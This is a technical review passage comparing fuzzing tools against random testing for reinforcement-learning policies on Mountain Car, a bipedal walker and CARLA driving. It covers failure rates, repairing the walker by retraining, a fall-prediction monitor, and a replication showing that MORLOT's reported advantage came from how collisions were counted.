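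The tasks were Mountain Car, the two-legged walker and driving in CARLA. Kang and colleagues couldn't obtain the driving policies from earlier studies, so they tested a published one called Roach. They ran each method five times per task, for twelve hours each time, with the settings its creators recommend. A failure counted only if a second, more robust policy passed from the same initial state. The table gives the average number of tests and of unique failures, and the share of tests that produced a unique failure.

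| Method | Mountain Car: tests | Failures | Per test | Walker: tests | Failures | Per test | CARLA: tests | Failures | Per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 626,885 | 5,731 | 0.91% | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 2,377 | 157 | 6.61% |
| MDPFuzz | 446,376 | 5,861 | 1.31% | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 1,909 | 291 | 15.19% |
| QDFuzz | 453,012 | 5,455 | 1.20% | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 2,175 | 195 | 9.02% |
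| G-Model | 247,001 | 1,210 | 0.49% | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% | 2,380 | 188 | 7.92% |
| CureFuzz | 86,480 | 1,045 | 1.21% | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2,217 | 140 | 6.33% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 86,868 | 1,048 | 1.21% | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 2,067 | 77 | 3.81% |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks. Random testing came second on Mountain Car and the walker, ahead of four tools designed to improve on it.

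### Speed and guidance

Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to its light calculations, which let it run many tests. That can't explain its lead over random testing, because MDPFuzz ran fewer tests than random testing on every task. To separate the number of tests from the failure rate, the table below divides each method's figures by those of random testing. The first number in each cell is the ratio of tests run, the second is the ratio of failures per test, and their product is the ratio of total failures. Some products are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

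| Method | Mountain Car | Walker | CARLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MDPFuzz | 0.71 × 1.44 = 1.02 | 0.81 × 1.84 = 1.49 | 0.80 × 2.31 = 1.85 |
| QDFuzz | 0.72 × 1.32 = 0.95 | 0.30 × 3.08 = 0.91 | 0.92 × 1.36 = 1.24 |
| G-Model | 0.39 × 0.54 = 0.21 | 0.23 × 0.58 = 0.13 | 1.00 × 1.20 = 1.20 |
| CureFuzz | 0.14 × 1.32 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 0.63 = 0.12 | 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 0.14 × 1.32 = 0.18 | 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.01 | 0.87 × 0.56 = 0.49 |

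On the walker, the policy failed MDPFuzz's tests 84% more often than random ones, so MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing even though it ran 19% fewer tests. QDFuzz had the highest failure rate of any method, but MDPFuzz found more failures because it was faster and ran 2.7 times as many tests.

On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz's guidance produced clearly more failures per test than random testing, but its slower testing almost cancelled out the gain. It found 130 more failures in total, but that lead is about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

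A CARLA test takes about 18 seconds, nearly all of it simulation, so most methods ran a similar number of tests, and their ranking depends mainly on failures per test. For example, G-Model found about an eighth as many failures as random testing on the walker but 20% more in CARLA.

### Large differences between runs in CARLA

The CARLA failure counts varied widely for the four tools that mutate stored initial states, with standard deviations between 42% and 68% of the average. The standard deviation was only 9% of the average for G-Model and 4.5% for random testing, which generate new initial states. The results of a mutation-based search probably depend heavily on whether it happens on an area with many failures early.

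If MDPFuzz's failure counts follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 55%, about one run in five would find fewer failures than random testing's average of 157. That risk matters to a tester who has time for only one twelve-hour run.

The number of tests MDPFuzz ran in CARLA also varied by 33%, compared with less than 4% for every other method. One run that stopped about a third of the way through would produce that figure. The advantage in failures per test is somewhat more secure than the advantage in total failures, at about three standard errors compared with two, but it is still based on only five runs.

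### Searches that ended early

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped before their twelve hours were up on the two simpler tasks. Both tools remove seeds aggressively, and Kang and colleagues report that the tools ran out of seeds within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight on the walker. Their low test counts therefore make them look slower than they are. If CureFuzz had continued on Mountain Car at the same speed and failure rate, it would have found at least 3,100 failures instead of 1,045, still far fewer than random testing found.

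On the walker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in each of five runs. Its search is random, so the identical counts probably mean that the tool or its setup limits the total.

Stopping early also distorts the area under the curve of failures against time, which measures how soon failures appear. Over the twelve-hour budget, a failure found in hour four should add eight hours to the area, so CureFuzz's 1,045 failures on Mountain Car should give at least 8,360. The reported area is 943, apparently because Kang and colleagues stopped counting when CureFuzz stopped. If the area covered all twelve hours, CureFuzz would score higher than G-Model (7,246) but still lower than random testing (35,330).

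Among the tools that ran to the end, QDFuzz found 9% fewer failures than random testing on the walker, but its area was 12% larger because it found more failures early on. With a shorter time limit, it would have found more than random testing.

### Which version of MDPFuzz won

Because of Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, Kang and colleagues chose an updated version of MDPFuzz. They describe the original tool's density model but don't state whether the updated version still used it.

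The replication's code is a single program that can run the fuzzer with or without density, as well as random testing, according to its PyPI download page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*. A tester could install the updated version and still leave density switched on.

The speed of the tests is better evidence. On the walker, MDPFuzz took about 0.120 seconds per test and random testing about 0.097, so all of MDPFuzz's guidance added only 0.023 seconds. He and colleagues had measured 0.970 seconds per test for the original tool's calculations on the same task, over 40 times as much. They used different hardware and the older code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the replication, density also more than doubled the total running time on the walker. That would have left MDPFuzz with about half as many tests as random testing, but it ran 81% as many.

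MDPFuzz very probably ran with its density guidance turned off. Kang and colleagues' own comments also suggest this, since they call its guidance "sensitivity-driven" and contrast its low overhead with the time that SeqDivFuzz spends calculating coverage.

If so, the result supports mutation guided by low reward and sensitivity, with no measure of novelty. It would also explain why MDPFuzz found more failures than CureFuzz on the walker here but fewer in the comparison by He and colleagues. Removing density would have eliminated the calculations that slowed MDPFuzz most.

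The benchmark doesn't separate the effects of low reward and sensitivity, but sensitivity is the more likely source of the advantage on Mountain Car. MDPFuzz averaged about one generation per failure there, which suggests that most failures came from mutating an original seed just once. Sensitivity determines which original seeds get mutated, while the low-reward rule would have played little part in those failures because it determines which mutants to keep as parents.

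On the walker, *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* ranks quality-diversity search, MDPFuzz and random testing in the same order by failures per test as the new benchmark, but reports much smaller gains over random testing. The larger gains in the new benchmark may come from its much longer search, which gives a fuzzer more time to return to productive seeds. Running without the density model may also have helped MDPFuzz. The earlier paper suggests that poor settings for that model may have held MDPFuzz back on Lunar Lander.

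### The variety of the failures

The tool that found the most failures did not find the most kinds of failure. The table gives the average number of groups that each method's failures fell into, by initial state and by behaviour. On Mountain Car, every average was between 2.0 and 2.8.

| Method | Walker, initial states | Walker, behaviour | CARLA, initial states | CARLA, behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
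| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 failures fell into two behavioural groups in every run, the fewest the grouping method can produce. Random testing found about half as many failures but three times as many groups. MDPFuzz had evidently found a few weaknesses and kept returning to them, as expected of a search that favours its most promising seeds.

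Random testing also did almost as well as QDFuzz on the walker, although QDFuzz is designed to find varied behaviour. SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz, which both use novelty as guidance, scored high for behaviour only in CARLA, where their scores varied by more than half between runs.

### Almost no shared failures

Kang and colleagues compared the initial states from which each method found failures and saw almost no overlap between methods on any task. They conclude that the methods explore different regions, and suggest combining a fast method such as MDPFuzz with one that seeks variety.

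But two methods can search the same region and still share hardly any initial states. If each of the 15 terrain sections can have one of four ground types, the walker has about 1.07 billion possible terrains. At a failure rate of 1.81%, about 19 million make the robot fall. Two independent random samples of these failing terrains, one of 8,026 and one of 11,945, would have about five in common. In Mountain Car, where the initial state consists of two continuous numbers, two runs of random testing would share almost no initial states.

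Chance would therefore produce near-zero overlap even if the methods searched in the same places. Comparing two runs of the same method would show how much overlap to expect. A more direct test of the claim would group the failures of all methods together and count the groups that contain failures from more than one method.

The advice to combine tools may still be right. In CARLA, the differences in variety suggest that G-Model and CureFuzz find behaviour that MDPFuzz misses.

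### Repairing the walker

Failures are useful to a developer if training on them makes the policy safer. Kang and colleagues tested this only on the walker, because Mountain Car was too simple for a meaningful result and CARLA would have taken more than a month of training.

For each method, they built a training set of 10,000 transitions from failing episodes and 90,000 from the policy's original training data. A transition is one step of an episode, with the state, the action and what followed. They weighted the failing transitions ten times as heavily as the rest, so failures made up about 53% of what the policy trained on. After 50,000 small updates, they ran all six methods on the repaired policy for another twelve hours each.

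The table shows how the number of failures changed compared with the unrepaired policy. Each row is a repair, and each column is a method used to test the repaired policy.

| Failures used for the repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
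| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| QDFuzz | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Kang and colleagues highlight the bottom right cell. After the policy was trained on the failures QDFuzz had found, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures, the largest reduction for any tool retesting a policy trained on its own failures. They suggest that varied failures make better training material.

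The rest of that column makes this doubtful. Four other repairs reduced QDFuzz's count by more, including the one based on random failures. QDFuzz's count seems to fall after almost any retraining, so we can infer little from a large drop about the failures used. The policy repaired with QDFuzz's failures did 30.7% worse than before when tested with MDPFuzz.

Only the repair that used SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the failure count under every method, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. (Kang and colleagues give the lower end as 17.5% in their text, but their table doesn't support that.) SeqDivFuzz had found fewer than 100 failures, while MDPFuzz had found thousands. However, every training set contained the same number of failing transitions, so MDPFuzz's extra failures had little chance to improve its repair.

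Several of these differences may be noise. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 failures on the unrepaired policy, and a count of that size varies by about 9 by chance, so most of the changes in its column mean little. CureFuzz's counts barely change, perhaps because of the same limit that capped it at 1,000 failures in the main comparison.

The two experiments also evidently ran under different conditions. Before any repair, QDFuzz found 2,418 failures in this experiment and 7,330 in the main comparison, although the task and time limit were the same. Random testing found 4,399 and 8,026, respectively. QDFuzz's count was therefore 67% lower for reasons unrelated to repair, a larger drop than its own repair produced.

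The repairs look less effective on ordinary tests. The original policy failed on 1.6% of these tests. The failure rate fell to 1.3% after training on failures from MDPFuzz or G-Model, stayed the same for SeqDivFuzz, and rose to 1.7% for CureFuzz, 1.9% for QDFuzz and 2.6% for random testing. The increase for random testing is hard to reconcile with another result, in which the number of failures random testing found fell by 8.1% after the same repair. Both figures should measure roughly the same thing.

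Most failures after repair were new, occurring on tests that the original policy had passed. After the QDFuzz repair, the policy failed on 1.9% of ordinary tests, and new failures accounted for 1.5 of those 1.9 percentage points. The repair therefore removed about three-quarters of the old failures but added slightly more new ones than it removed. Even after the MDPFuzz repair, new failures accounted for 0.9 of the 1.3 percentage points.

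Retraining on falls may have damaged skills the policy already had. Alternatively, any small change to the policy may alter which terrains make it fall, which would be unsurprising because the walker's episodes diverge after tiny changes. Retraining the policy on normal transitions alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### Recognising a fall before it happens

Kang and colleagues also used the walker's failures to train a monitor that predicts during an episode whether the robot will fall. Each example is 25 consecutive steps, either the last 25 before a fall or a random stretch of a successful walk. Monitors trained on one method's failures correctly classified between 93.2% and 100% of examples from each of the other methods. They raised false alarms on at most 5.2% of normal stretches.

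So the falls look alike shortly before they happen, whichever method found them. Predicting failure at that point is easier than predicting it from the initial state, since a robot 25 steps from falling may already be visibly off balance. The test doesn't show how early a monitor could warn of a fall, or whether the policy could still recover. Only 30% of the examples were failures, so a monitor that always predicted success would have been right 70% of the time.

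### Finding a first failure and finding many

MDPFuzz won this comparison, but in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, random testing found a first failure in fewer tests than MDPFuzz on three of four tasks. The margin was clear only on Cart Pole. The two results can both be right, because the experiments measured different things and tested different policies.

In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, a first failure was easy to find. At the measured failure rates, random testing would need about 110 tests to find one on Mountain Car, 55 on the walker and 15 in CARLA. Those tests would take less than eight seconds for each of the two simpler tasks and about five minutes for CARLA. The rest of the twelve hours went into finding more failures.

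A slow start hardly matters in a test of that length. If MDPFuzz had run 1,000 tests on the walker before its first failure, it would have lost two minutes and found about 33 fewer failures than the 11,945 it did find. On Lin and colleagues' measure, the same delay would have made it look 18 times worse than random testing.

The policies differed just as much. Lin and colleagues' policies failed on 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests, while the benchmark's failed on 0.9% to 6.6%. At a failure rate of 1.8%, a pool of 1,000 random initial states contains about 18 failures and many more near misses, so a fuzzer starts with good seeds. Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz only passing seeds, and probably few of those were close to the rare failures.

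On Mountain Car, the only task the two studies share, MDPFuzz outperformed random testing in both. It found a first failure with far fewer tests in one study and had a higher failure rate per test in the other, although both advantages shrink when preparation or running time is included. The apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing results on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a humanoid with results on the walker and CARLA. Nobody has measured both first failures and total failures for the same policies across all of these tasks.

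### A replication on driving systems

Random testing also did better than expected in another independent comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an evaluation of MORLOT, a tool by Haq and colleagues. Like adaptive stress testing, MORLOT uses reinforcement learning to change the surroundings during the drive instead of only choosing the initial state. It can move the car in front, move a pedestrian or alter the weather.

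MORLOT's main guidance signal is closeness to a violation. For collisions, the reward is one divided by the distance in metres, so a gap of 2 metres gives 0.5 and a gap of half a metre gives 2. A collision gives a million. MORLOT has similar rewards for leaving the lane, running out of time and breaking traffic rules.

Haq and colleagues had reported that MORLOT clearly outperformed random changes to the surroundings. Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the published code that affected how the simulator detected violations. The simulator used collision sensors for MORLOT, but by default it used calculated distances for random testing. In many real collisions, the calculated distance was small but not zero, so these collisions were not counted as violations for random testing.

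Each of the six methods tested a driving policy called TransFuser in CARLA, with 20 four-hour runs on each of three routes. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensors, random testing matched MORLOT on every route. The reported advantage had come from the way the experiment counted collisions.

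Giamattei and colleagues traced MORLOT's poor performance to two design choices. The tool stores what it learns about each state in a table, and it treats every combination of 19 precise numbers as a separate state. The same state almost never came up twice, so the tool could hardly learn anything. It also tends to target whichever remaining type of violation currently gives the highest reward. Getting close to fixed objects such as traffic signs gave high rewards, so MORLOT spent much of its time trying to cause collisions with them, but none happened.

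They then built a simpler tester that uses a neural network instead of a table and targets only collisions with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route.

The left turn shows how a severity measure can mislead a search. The tester learned to reduce the distance between the cars by steering the car in front back towards the one under test, but getting closer didn't lead to collisions. On the right-turn route, the same behaviour often drove the car in front into a roadside obstacle, where it stopped with its rear in the lane and the tested car hit it.

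Random testing was also unusually well suited to the left turn. Only 4 of the 17 actions control the speed or steering of the car in front, and each changes them only slightly, so random choices tend to cancel out and the car goes almost straight. On that route, an obstacle stands directly ahead at the start of the bend, so a car that fails to turn hits it and blocks the lane.
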